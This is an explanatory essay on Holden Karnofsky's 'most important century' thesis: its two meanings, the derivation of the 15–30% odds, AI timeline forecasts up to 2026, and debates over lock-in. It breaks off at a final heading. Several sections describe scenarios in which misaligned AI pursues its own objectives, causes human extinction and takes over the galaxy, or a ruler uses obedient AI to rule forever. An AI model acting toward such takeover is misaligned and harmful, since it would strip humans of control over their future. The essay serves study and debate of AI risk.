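# What Holden Karnofsky Means by "Most Important Century"

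## The blog series and the claim that needed defining

The "most important century" is the hypothesis that the 21st century could matter more for humanity than any other, because people may build artificial intelligence that takes over the work of science and engineering. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large philanthropic organisation, argued for it in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021. His short supplement, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, separates two senses of the phrase and gives rough odds for each.

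On the blog's *About* page (2021), Karnofsky introduced himself as co-CEO of Open Philanthropy and co-founder of GiveWell. GiveWell looks for charities with good evidence behind them, such as those that hand out malaria nets. Open Philanthropy takes bigger risks with its grants, and the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky* places it among the largest funders of work on AI risk since 2015. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. In the series' acknowledgements, Karnofsky had already thanked her for reading drafts and named her brother Dario, Anthropic's CEO, among the people from whom much of his thinking came.

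Karnofsky wrote the series partly for practical reasons. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that Open Philanthropy was using this hypothesis to direct large amounts of money and talent, while the case for it was in whiteboard sessions and loose Google Docs that sceptics could not examine. A research team at Open Philanthropy then wrote up the main pieces as technical reports, but these were dense, and nobody had shown how they fitted together. The blog series was meant to do that, in eleven posts and a guest post. In its table of contents, *"Most important century" series: roadmap*, Karnofsky says he would be glad if the series drew more attention to the possibility, or criticism that changed his mind. He ended with a "Call to Vigilance" and did not ask readers to rush into action, because he thought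 it very unclear which actions would help.

### From automated research to a galaxy-wide civilization

Karnofsky starts with what the far future might look like, then asks how soon it could come, and only then turns to the technology that could bring it. The steps in the argument are easier to follow in the order they would happen.

In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky calls AI "transformative" if it is powerful enough to bring about a new and qualitatively different future. He focuses on a particular kind he calls PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Because "transformative" describes an effect on the world and PASTA describes an ability, the claim that PASTA would be transformative is a step in the argument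 that needs support. It also matters how much "essentially all" covers, and Karnofsky later conceded, in one of the follow-ups listed in the roadmap, that he could have done more on how complete the automation has to be.

The support comes from what happens when researchers are software. In the 80,000 Hours interview Karnofsky asks his listeners to imagine an automated scientist who does everything a human scientist does and whom one can copy and run at higher speed. Put some made-up numbers on that. A human battery chemist takes about twenty-five years to raise and train, and at the end there is one chemist. A laboratory with one digital chemist and enough computers could start a thousand copies in an afternoon. If each ran at ten times human speed, the group would get through ten thousand researcher-years of thinking in a year. (Thinking only: a battery that needs six months of charging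 and discharging still needs six months.)

Copying could also restart an old feedback loop. In his summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky says that for most of history more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. In his example, eight people have eight ideas, each of which raises the harvest by half, so 8 units of food become 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205. That feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop stalled a couple of centuries ago, when families stopped turning extra wealth into extra children, and growth settled at a few percent a year. With PASTA, extra wealth could again produce extra minds, this time on computers. Karnofsky concludes that technology people would expect in 100,000 years might arrive in ten.

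Out of such an explosion he expects one of two kinds of successor, though he leaves room for "something else".

One is digital people, who would be conscious people made of software and living in virtual environments. Karnofsky explained the idea to the 80,000 Hours audience using the example of Jerry Rice, an American football player whose likeness in a yearly video game grew more realistic with each edition. A digital person would be the end point of that trend, a simulation that responds to everything exactly as the original would. One way to create a digital person is to upload a human brain. Whoever controlled the software could copy digital people, run them fast or slow, or reset them. Karnofsky thinks the outcome could be anything from a world without disease to one in which some people hold absolute power over others.

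Karnofsky thinks digital people would probably be conscious, and borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers to explain why. In it, a person's neurons are replaced one by one with devices that fire in exactly the same way. The person notices nothing and reports being conscious throughout, which suggests to Karnofsky that consciousness depends on what the brain computes and not on what it is made of. A sceptic can answer that the person's experience might change even if their reports do not. Most of Karnofsky's argument does not depend on settling this dispute, because a digital chemist who felt nothing would do the same chemistry. But the dispute affects the stakes, since life could go well or badly for a galaxy full of digital people only if they were conscious.

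The other possible successor is misaligned AI. In a footnote to *The Most Important Century*, the PDF of the whole series, Karnofsky defines it as advanced AI that pursues its own objectives, which are incompatible with human existence. In this scenario, humans lose control of events to something that doesn't resemble them in any important way. Karnofsky points out that even after causing human extinction, the AI could go on to build its own technology and spread through space.

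The last link is a stable civilization across the galaxy. Spacecraft carry robots to other stars, the robots mine materials and build settlements that run on starlight, and whoever directs the expansion may be able to fix the settlements' values for billions of years. In the first essay, as it appears in an early e-book of *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky gives more than a 50% chance that Earth's descendants will never fill the galaxy, but he rejects the view that they almost certainly never will. Space settlement could prove impossible, for instance, or humanity could destroy itself and leave no intelligent machines behind.

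### What the two-point thesis left open

Karnofsky condenses all this in the roadmap into two points, each of which he says has "a good chance" of being true.

1. During this century people will develop technologies that end the role of humans as we know them as "the main force in world events". The century is also the last chance to shape how that change goes.
2. Whatever takes over as the main force will create highly stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, and this century's transition could shape all of it.

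He adds that he finds it very unclear whether this would be good or bad.

The wording of these two points stayed the same in the early e-book and in the copy he posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 September 2021, *The Most Important Century: Sequence Introduction*. They summarize the series well, but they leave readers to work out much of what "most important century" means.

The two points differ on whom the century is important to. Karnofsky's opening sentence calls this the most important century "for humanity", which fits the first point. The second point is about beings who may not be human, in a period when humans as we know them may play no part. Suppose AI takes over from humans in 2070, and the civilization that follows keeps changing its values and rulers for another million years. The first point would then be true and the second false, and the roadmap gives no way to decide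 whether the 21st century was still the most important one.

It is just as vague about the comparison. "Ever" seems to set this century against every other, including future ones, but the two points describe only what might happen in this one, so they don't rule out a bigger turning point in the year 5000. They also don't specify whether a century's importance depends on how much happens in it or on how much influence the people alive in it have. Karnofsky cares about influence. In his Cold Takes summary, he says that he means more than significant events, and that people living now have the chance to affect huge numbers of people to come.

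The phrase "a good chance" covers both points, although the second requires everything in the first and much more, so it must be less likely. The phrase also combines two uncertainties, whether the technology will arrive by 2100 and what will follow if it does. One reader might doubt that AI will automate science this century, while another might expect it to but think humans would stay in charge. Both would reject the thesis, for unrelated reasons. Distinguishing their views requires estimating the odds of what follows, assuming PASTA has been built.

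### The supplement

Karnofsky supplies such odds in the Cold Takes supplement, a page of fewer than a thousand words. He gave it little prominence. In a footnote to the roadmap's introduction of the two points, he directs readers to it but warns that it is "not likely to be of interest to most readers". He lists it again at the end of the roadmap, among the posts that elaborate on the main series, and in the Cold Takes PDF it is an appendix that starts on page 202.

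The supplement's page shows no date. The dated list of posts on the front page of Cold Takes starts on 13 July 2021 and includes neither the supplement nor the roadmap. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates Karnofsky's roadmap to 30 June 2021, two weeks before the first listed post, so that may be the day he created the page rather than the day readers could first see it. The bibliography gives only the year 2021 for the supplement.

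The best clue to when the supplement came out is the "burden of proof" post of 17 August 2021. Just after stating his probabilities, Karnofsky says he has put more detail on the phrase elsewhere and links to the supplement. If the original post included that sentence, the supplement was out by then. But the copy with the link dates from 2025, and Karnofsky did add links to posts after publishing them. In the first essay of the early Cold Takes e-book, he promises an argument about fixed values "in a future piece", and at the same spot in the later PDF he writes "now available here and here".

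Two details still favour the earlier date. The probabilities in the August post match those in the supplement. The e-book, which Karnofsky put together before the series was complete in mid-September, also has a footnote mark in the roadmap at the same words where the PDF points to the supplement. So publication was certainly in 2021 and probably by 17 August, but the exact day is unknown.

The supplement is only loosely a reply to critics. Karnofsky names no objector and quotes no objection, but he does anticipate some. In the only footnote, he considers the objection that earlier centuries also shaped the future, and near the end he asks what would still hold if the label turned out to be wrong. When a reader later questioned whether "most important century" was the best framing, he pointed to the supplement as his answer.

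The supplement has three parts. In the first, Karnofsky takes "most important century" to mean most important for humanity, because humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. In the second, he gives the phrase a larger and less likely meaning, most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. In the third, he explains that he intended the phrase mainly as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be.

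## The two meanings and the odds attached to them

Karnofsky's first meaning, the most important century for humanity, requires that humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. In the Cold Takes supplement, he says this could happen if civilization ended entirely, or if it changed so much that people like us no longer existed or made up only a very small part of the population. He thinks a world of digital people would reach that point pretty quickly. He also counts a scenario in which misaligned AI spreads across the galaxy while humans become fairly irrelevant.

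Humans could be outnumbered without losing influence. If ten billion humans in 2090 shared the planet with a trillion AI workers that all obeyed a human parliament, humans would be about 1% of the population but would still make the decisions. Karnofsky puts "main force" in the definition and mentions population only when he explains it, so influence is probably what counts. But if the AI workers did all the science and building on human orders, a reader could call either group the main force. Many people hope for roughly that future, so the likelihood of the first meaning depends considerably on which group the reader picks.

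Karnofsky calls such a century important because the people alive before the change can shape it. Digital people could multiply too fast for ordinary humans to keep up, so who the first ones are, and what virtual conditions they start in, could matter for a very long time. If a company uploaded a hundred volunteers and made a million copies of each within a year, the temperaments of those hundred and the rules of their virtual world would shape a population of 100 million before most governments had debated the matter. If misaligned AI takes over instead, humans and anything like them may permanently lose the chance to be in charge.

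People in earlier centuries also shaped this future, since without them there would be no computers, but Karnofsky says in his footnote that the effects of their actions were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions close to the transition. A medieval monk who copied a mathematics text may have helped bring about the computer, but he couldn't have intended to. An engineer who decides what the first digital people can see and do can predict much better what the decision will affect.

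### Important to humans, or to everyone

The first meaning is relative to a species. Karnofsky suggests that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been a past one, perhaps one in which humans started to emerge. The most important century for whatever comes after humans may be a future one, though it could also be this one. If digital people ran the galaxy by the year 5000 and fought a war that decided its fate, that might be their most important century, but the 21st could still be the one in which humans as we know them had the most say.

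The chimpanzee example fits the rest of the definition badly, though. Karnofsky thinks this century matters to humans because it is their best opportunity to influence what follows, and chimpanzees never had such an opportunity. The rise of humans left chimpanzees in shrinking forests and zoos, and they could do nothing about it.

Karnofsky's second meaning covers all intelligent life in our galaxy, not just one species. Stable civilizations with "locked in" values might fill the galaxy, and the 21st century would qualify as the most important if enough of that locking in happened before the century ended.

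The stakes are higher under the second meaning because the result would affect everyone who came later. With lock-in, even after the sun had grown too hot for life on Earth, the distant descendants of the first digital people could still be living with choices that humans made before the takeover. The second meaning is also less likely, because the new rulers must be able to settle the galaxy and keep a society stable, and must fix enough of that society's character by 2100.

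Karnofsky puts this in perspective by imagining similar claims from other times. Because the world has changed faster and faster, later speakers could single out shorter periods. A talking bacterium might have claimed to live in the most important 5 billion years, an early animal in the most important eon, and someone in the Scientific Revolution in the most important millennium. A digital person in 2080 might claim the most important decade, since a decade could feel as long to them as a century or more does to us. Their successors might claim the most important day.

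Karnofsky says they could all be right, which is true because the shorter periods can fall inside the longer ones. The bacterium's 5 billion years include the animal's eon, which includes the millennium. But two separate centuries couldn't both be the most important one for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

### How the odds become "15–30%"

If something like PASTA arrives this century, Karnofsky gives the first meaning "at least" a 50% chance of being right and the second "at least" 25%. He calls these figures rough. He also points out that the second is half the first, so in effect he gives lock-in on a galactic scale about a 50% chance once humans have stopped being the main force.

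Karnofsky states these figures without deriving them. A derivation might give separate odds, with reasons, for digital people, misaligned AI and anything else that could take over. The arguments in the series make those outcomes easier to believe in, but they fall well short of supporting a specific probability. Most of the research behind the series was about when transformative AI would arrive. In the August 2021 "burden of proof" post, he describes hundreds of pages of technical reports that focused almost entirely on that question.

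Karnofsky gave more than a 10% chance that this date would come by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. *AI Timelines* lists the estimates he drew on. A survey of AI researchers implied about 70% by 2100, although a minority who answered slightly different questions gave much later dates. The "biological anchors" method gave about 80%. It estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when that would be cheap enough for someone to try.

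In the August post, Karnofsky chains three probabilities together. He starts with the two-thirds chance of PASTA, then gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon afterward stop being the main force. Given that, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable galactic civilization. The multiplication is short:

- First meaning: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%.
- Second meaning: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%.

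Karnofsky rounds both results down a little and reports a "15-30% chance" that the century is the most important "in one sense or another". The two ends of the range are estimates for different claims, not a margin of error around one estimate. The 30% is the chance that humans lose their place as the main force, and the 15% is the chance of the galactic civilization.

The results depend heavily on the chance of PASTA. An Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors" estimated the chance of human-level AI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. Its best guess was 20% by 2100, within a range of 5% to 35%. The table compares the 20% estimate with Karnofsky's two-thirds and with the 90% a more confident reader might choose.

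| Chance of PASTA by 2100 | First meaning, at least | Second meaning, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 45% | 22.5% |

Karnofsky doubted that the exact probability mattered much. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he raised the possibility that many of the practical conclusions would hold even if the chance of living in the most important century were only 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the lowest figure in the table.

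### Gaps in the calculation

The "15–30%" range omits the words "at least" from the estimates behind it. A chance of at least 50% could be 90%, and two-thirds of 90% is 60%. Given a two-thirds chance of PASTA, the 33% and 17% are therefore lower bounds, and quoting them as Karnofsky's best guesses understates his claim.

Karnofsky also leaves out ways the first meaning could come true without PASTA. His definition includes the end of civilization, which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause without AI. Suppose the chance of that is 6% in a century without PASTA. If the chance of PASTA is two-thirds, including this possibility adds 2 percentage points to the 33%. If the chance of PASTA is 20%, it adds almost 5 points to the 10%, so the omission matters most to people who doubt that PASTA is coming. This would be a strange way for the claim to come true, however, because if nobody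 survived and nothing replaced them, people alive now would have had a last chance to prevent the disaster but no later civilization to shape.

A larger problem is that Karnofsky attaches the same odds to two different events. In August he asks whether the new main force "will be able to create" a stable galactic civilization, but in the supplement he asks whether enough locking in happens this century. A civilization of digital people could have the necessary technology in 2090 and take another two hundred years to decide how to use it, which would meet the August condition but not the supplement's. If a civilization with the ability had a two-thirds chance of using it by 2100, the 17% would fall to about 11%. Karnofsky could still defend 25% as a minimum for both events, but only if he thought the ability itself was considerably more likely than that.

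A single conditional probability has to cover both PASTA arriving in 2030 and PASTA arriving in 2095, when only five years of the century would remain for everything else to happen. In August, Karnofsky wrote that humans would lose their place "soon afterward" but gave no deadline, so a takeover in 2103 would fit his wording and still fall outside the century.

The 50% figure could also average over large differences between early and late arrivals. By Karnofsky's estimates, about three-quarters of the chance of PASTA this century falls before 2060. If the odds of the first meaning were 60% for an arrival by 2060 and 20% for a later one, the weighted average would be his 50%, but anyone who became sure of an early arrival should switch to 60%. New evidence about when PASTA will arrive can therefore change the conditional odds as well as the chance of PASTA.

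### The 2021 forecast five years on

There has been a lot of such evidence. Karnofsky's schedule is now of historical interest, and the people who follow AI most closely argue more about the next few years than about 2060. Their forecasts are hard to compare with his because hardly anyone forecasts PASTA itself. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" as a common mistake.

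Some forecasters pick milestones narrower than PASTA. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A company could reach that point with humans still choosing every experiment. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

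Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, considers a wider milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. In July he thought this plausible in 2028, and said the year's evidence had brought his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by about a year. But he also thought progress could take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how many skills the automated researchers would need, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow them down. Fully automating AI research would also cover only one science, whereas PASTA covers essentially all of them, though the first might quickly lead to the second.

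Anthropic gave an even nearer date for more general abilities. It told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* By this it meant AI with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. That is close to PASTA, but a system could have such abilities and still depend on people to run the laboratory.

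Specialists disagree about how soon such systems will come. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Such a system would go well beyond automating research and come close to the first meaning. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, by contrast, Ord thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away.

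None of these people was answering Karnofsky's question about 2100. Still, even Erdil, who was more cautious than Kokotajlo in their debate, thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040, twenty years before Karnofsky's 50% date for PASTA. Someone with views like these would probably start from the bottom row of the table. But even if PASTA were certain, the floors would rise only to 50% and 25%, the conditional odds that Karnofsky never derived. The sooner someone expects PASTA, the more the whole claim depends on those odds.

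### Karnofsky's later statements

Since joining Anthropic, Karnofsky has discussed related odds in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from July 2025. He said he often uses AI research and development as a measurable stand-in for AGI. He put the chance of a "capabilities explosion" at 50/50 if AI systems could do all of that work about as well as humans, mind for mind. He first described the explosion as several years' worth of progress within six to twelve months, and a little later as godlike intelligence within a year. He gave the same odds for two very different events, so the figure is best read as a sign that he is unsure.

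It doesn't replace the 50% estimate from 2021 either, since AI could improve explosively while humans kept control of it, or improve slowly and still displace them.

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Anthropic's safety policy, that the company's leadership saw "a reasonable probability" of reaching its advanced capability thresholds within two years. One of those thresholds concerns AI research and development. Two years is much sooner than 2036, the date for which he had given odds of "more than 10%" in 2021. But he was reporting his employer's expectation, without a number, about a milestone narrower than PASTA, so the post gives no new forecast for PASTA and no new odds for the most important century.

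By 2025, Karnofsky was giving more attention to the risk of a human takeover. He told 80,000 Hours that the danger of someone using AI to rule the world forever had received too little attention compared with misaligned AI. He put the risk below 50% and thought it was probably lower than the risk of a takeover by AI, though perhaps not by much.

In one version of the danger, a head of state makes digital copies of himself to supervise everyone. That would fit the 2021 scheme, because digital people would be in charge. But a ruler might also remain biological and rely on obedient AI. If he permanently fixed the world's values, a galaxy-wide lock-in could begin with a human still in command. Karnofsky's August calculation leaves out this case, because he counts a lasting galactic civilization only after humans have stopped being the main force.

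## How one century could settle the long-run future

For the arrival of PASTA to lead to a "most important century," science and technology would have to speed up until changes that normally take many centuries happen in one, and some of the results would have to last. Karnofsky's first meaning of the phrase depends mainly on the speed-up, and his second depends on both the speed-up and the lasting results. In late 2021 he called each of these a weak point of the series.

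### Many centuries in one

The talking bacterium and the later speakers in the Cold Takes supplement each name a shorter "most important" period than the last, which illustrates the speed-up. The periods shrink unevenly. An eon is about a million times as long as a millennium, but a millennium is only a hundred times as long as a decade, so nobody could use the sequence to predict what comes next. Karnofsky uses it to suggest that a short period can contain as much change as a much longer one once did. If so, one century could contain several upheavals as large as the Scientific Revolution.

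Digital people would also experience more time than actually passes. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, from July 2021, Karnofsky suggests that they might run thousands or even millions of times faster than humans. At ten times human speed, a decade would feel like a century, and at about 36,500 times, a day would.

If a society of digital people began in 2080 and ran at a thousand times human speed, its members would experience 20,000 years by 2100. Their government could spend two hundred years of its own time deciding what to do with the galaxy and finish in about ten weeks of calendar time.

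Spacecraft wouldn't speed up in the same way. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could fill the galaxy this century. At most, someone could decide who sets out and which rules they take with them.

### The last one percent

All this assumes that AI can do nearly everything research requires. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, from October 2021, Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI could do only 99% of that work. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. Even with no human involved, some experiments take a long time.

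A research project might take 100 months, one of which is spent getting a regulator's approval. If AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project takes about two months, roughly a fiftyfold speed-up. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes a month, so the speed-up can't exceed 100 times as long as 1% of the work stays at human speed.

A hundredfold speed-up would still bring a century of progress every year. But Karnofsky's idea that 100,000 years' worth of technology might arrive in ten years requires a speed-up of 10,000 times. Humans could then keep at most 0.01% of the work, or about one hour in five years of full-time research. If they kept 10%, progress could speed up at most tenfold.

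The gap between 99% and 100% also affects the forecasts behind Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of PASTA. The survey he used asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. He concedes that some respondents may have pictured slightly weaker machines, or machines as clever as people but not trusted with certain jobs. If so, they were forecasting machines that might not cause an explosion in research.

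Karnofsky accepts the objection as "about right as stated" but replies that AI wouldn't need to automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Robots could use the extra energy and metal to build more computers, which would run more AI to design better robots. Space probes could take the process beyond Earth, where energy and metal are abundant.

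This narrows the problem, but the activities that remain include a lot of slow physical work. A new solar panel has to survive years of weather, and a chip factory takes years to build. The reply also works better for misaligned AI than for digital people, Karnofsky's other possible successor to humans. Misaligned AI would become dangerous with enough energy and materials, while digital people would also require new neuroscience. Karnofsky says only that AI might do this research through virtual experiments, learn much faster from real ones, or find some other way to make "digital descendants".

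Karnofsky expected further study to support his view, partly because he had judged in conversations how well informed each side was. He admitted that a detailed account of which activities AI could automate would be more reliable.

### AI research in 2026

AI companies now provide a partial test because they use AI heavily in their own research. The share of Google's new code that AI generates rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, though human developers still review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress.

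The 88% doesn't measure how much of the work remains at human speed. A change that once took four hours can be made at most 120 times faster if a programmer still spends two minutes on it, and at most eight times faster if the programmer spends half an hour. Both changes would count equally towards the 88%.

Google DeepMind also sets two thresholds for AI research, one for AI that can automate machine-learning research and one for AI that can greatly accelerate it. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the lab's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. FutureSearch gives a roughly 31% chance that the lab will report crossing at least one before the end of 2027.

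The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help falls far short of replacing the scientists, but it is hard to reconcile with October's report of no significant speed-up.

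At OpenAI, AI agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour in the research organisation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As recently as June 2026, the agents put in less than the humans. This is a rapid change, although agents can spend some of that time on bad ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the usual data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated.

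Outside software, checking results may be the slowest part of research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) identified validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science. Checking is faster in AI research because a computer can test a new program in minutes. The battery chemist's copies would still have to wait for their six-month tests.

AI is doing much more of the work than in 2021, and the human share could keep shrinking quickly. But Karnofsky's most dramatic predictions depend on the remaining human tasks eventually taking very little time, and nobody has measured how much time they take now across science.

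### What has kept societies changing

An enormous speed-up would make this the most important century for everyone who comes later only if its effects lasted. Karnofsky argues that they could last through lock-in, which could fix who rules a society as well as its values. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, from November 2021, he calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and tries to improve on it.

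Emperors and dictators who wanted to keep things as they were never managed it for long. One reason, Karnofsky says, is that rulers die, and a lot changes when power passes to their children or allies. Digital rulers wouldn't have to age. Their subjects wouldn't either, so they wouldn't have to be replaced by a new generation that wants something different. Once a virtual world had as many residents as its computers could run, its population might hardly change.

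Emperors also had little idea what most of their subjects were doing. Karnofsky calls this source of change "chaos". Whoever controlled a server could largely eliminate it by watching everyone in the virtual world. Droughts and shortages would matter less too, because digital people need few resources.

Most governments today don't try to stop their societies from changing, because they answer to people who want better lives. Karnofsky expects the room for improvement to shrink eventually, and some government might then prefer to keep what it has. This is a guess about what people will want, since the technology wouldn't itself create that preference.

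He adds that they would have endless chances to change their minds. A society that rejects lock-in can still choose it later, and may then never be able to go back. If the chance of choosing it were 1% per century, the chance of choosing it within 10,000 years would be 63%.

But the chance of lock-in in the first century would be only 1%, so this argument alone gives no reason to expect lock-in by 2100. The speed-up could give one, because at the same 1% per experienced century, the society that experiences 20,000 years between 2080 and 2100 would have about an 87% chance of lock-in. That chance would be much lower if the society used its early years to make lock-in harder.

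### Copies that correct each other

Over billions of years, even rare accidents would add up. Karnofsky's solution is error correction, which means keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo unwanted changes. His July 2021 example is a virtual world whose dictator reprograms it to reset whenever someone is about to replace him. The server running it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to interfere. He thought a fair and free society could use the same method to make sure no dictator ever gained power.

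Keeping several copies of a text can preserve it for a surprisingly long time. A society could store its constitution on 21 computers, each with a 1% chance of corrupting its copy in any given year. Once a year, the computers would compare copies and restore the majority version. The constitution would change only if at least 11 copies were corrupted in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this happening even once in five billion years is less than one in a million.

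A design flaw shared by all 21 computers, or one person with all their passwords, could still defeat the system. Preserving a text is also not the same as preserving a value, since judges can change what a constitution means without altering a word.

In 2021 Karnofsky could cite only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later developed the case in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that advanced AI could store complex values, not just written rules, and that error correction could preserve them. An exact copy of the original AI could decide new cases as the original would have, which helps with the problem of the judges. Keeping copies in many places would protect against large local disasters. Institutions could then become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

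That makes accidental change much less of an obstacle than it seemed in the 2021 series. But intelligent action is a very large exception, including action by rebels, hackers, rival governments and perhaps an AI much cleverer than the one guarding the constitution.

### Rivals

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had criticised Karnofsky on this point on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and competition between societies could keep the world changing. Karnofsky agrees that better technology is less likely to remove competition than to remove ageing or chaos. He offers three ways it might end anyway:

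- Whoever developed PASTA first could become too powerful for anyone else to challenge. Karnofsky thinks a lead of a few months could become the equivalent of several centuries.
- The major powers could foresee that danger and agree to divide up the galaxy, perhaps with some way to enforce the agreement.
- Settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

The value of a head start depends on how much research speeds up. If research ran a thousand times faster than today, a three-month lead would equal 250 years of progress at today's pace. The same lead would equal 25 years at a hundred times today's speed, and two and a half years at ten times. A human bottleneck that limited the speed-up would therefore weaken Karnofsky's case for lock-in as well as his case for explosive progress.

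A treaty would need to outlast the conditions that made everyone sign it. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would be easier in space. If defence proved easier, the galaxy might contain thousands of societies with different fixed values. That would still fit Karnofsky's second meaning, which doesn't require a single galactic government.

The philosopher William MacAskill brought lock-in to a wider audience in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that lock-in could happen through digital people, but that people in power could also create AI agents that share their goals, or write down the future they want and have AI pursue it. These other routes make lock-in easier because they don't need the neuroscience required to create digital people, which might never be developed. They also include the danger Karnofsky stressed in 2025, that a human ruler could use obedient AI to stay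 in power.

Hanson disagrees in his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, arguing that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change. Software doesn't die either, but it "rots". Bacteria, which scientists until recently thought immortal, still compete all the time.

These examples are better evidence against immortality than against error correction, since no city has ever been able to restore itself to an earlier state. Hanson makes a stronger point when he says MacAskill hasn't shown how one power would take over, except in the scenario where a single AI very quickly surpasses everyone else, which Hanson doubts. He also expects any power that did dominate Earth's civilization to meet competing aliens in about a billion years. Karnofsky notes that nobody has seen any sign of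 aliens. Even if Hanson is right, a billion years of fixed values would make the century that fixed them extraordinarily important.

History does little to settle the dispute. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. A critic on the blog Crooked Timber, in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), counts this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the contentious claims in MacAskill's book. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on the pattern, because he expects technology to remove the obstacles that defeated earlier attempts at permanence. But he then has no precedent for a society becoming permanent.

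The later work makes it more plausible that a dominant power could preserve its values for a very long time. It does not reduce Karnofsky's uncertainty about whether any power will become dominant, or whether it will do so by 2100.

### Three kinds of future

Karnofsky argues that his case holds even if Hanson is right about competition. He describes three kinds of long-run future. In the first, governments choose which features of their societies to make permanent. In the second, competition never ends but has predictable results, because the most productive and aggressive digital beings crowd out the rest. Karnofsky says Hanson's critique points to something like this. The population would grow until nearly everyone had to work almost all the time to survive. The third is "true dynamism", in which important events stay unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented the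 other two.

Karnofsky argues that if this century decides which of the three outcomes follows, it could be the most important century for all intelligent life, regardless of the outcome. Even if the galaxy ends up free and changing, the event that kept it free might be the most important one.

The argument works well for governments that choose lock-in, since their choices would last. Predictable competition supports Karnofsky's claim only if people alive now could stop it, for example by agreeing to limit population growth before the competition begins. If competition were going to produce a galaxy of hard workers whatever anyone did, they would have no more influence over the result than anyone else.

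True dynamism is the hardest future to reconcile with the claim that this century is the most important. Suppose people establish a free galaxy in 2095, and in the year 40,000 a dictator conquers it and fixes its values forever. The 21st century would have given trillions of people their freedom, but the dictator's century would have decided how nearly everyone afterwards lived. To rule that out, the founders would need to make freedom permanent, perhaps through institutions that undo any attempt at tyranny. This would lock in one feature of their society to keep the rest open to change. So true dynamism strongly supports the claim only if it includes some lock-in.

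MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", and recommends locking in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson thinks this could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than through competition. For Karnofsky, this means that an attempt to create the third future could lead to the first.

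### Without lock-in

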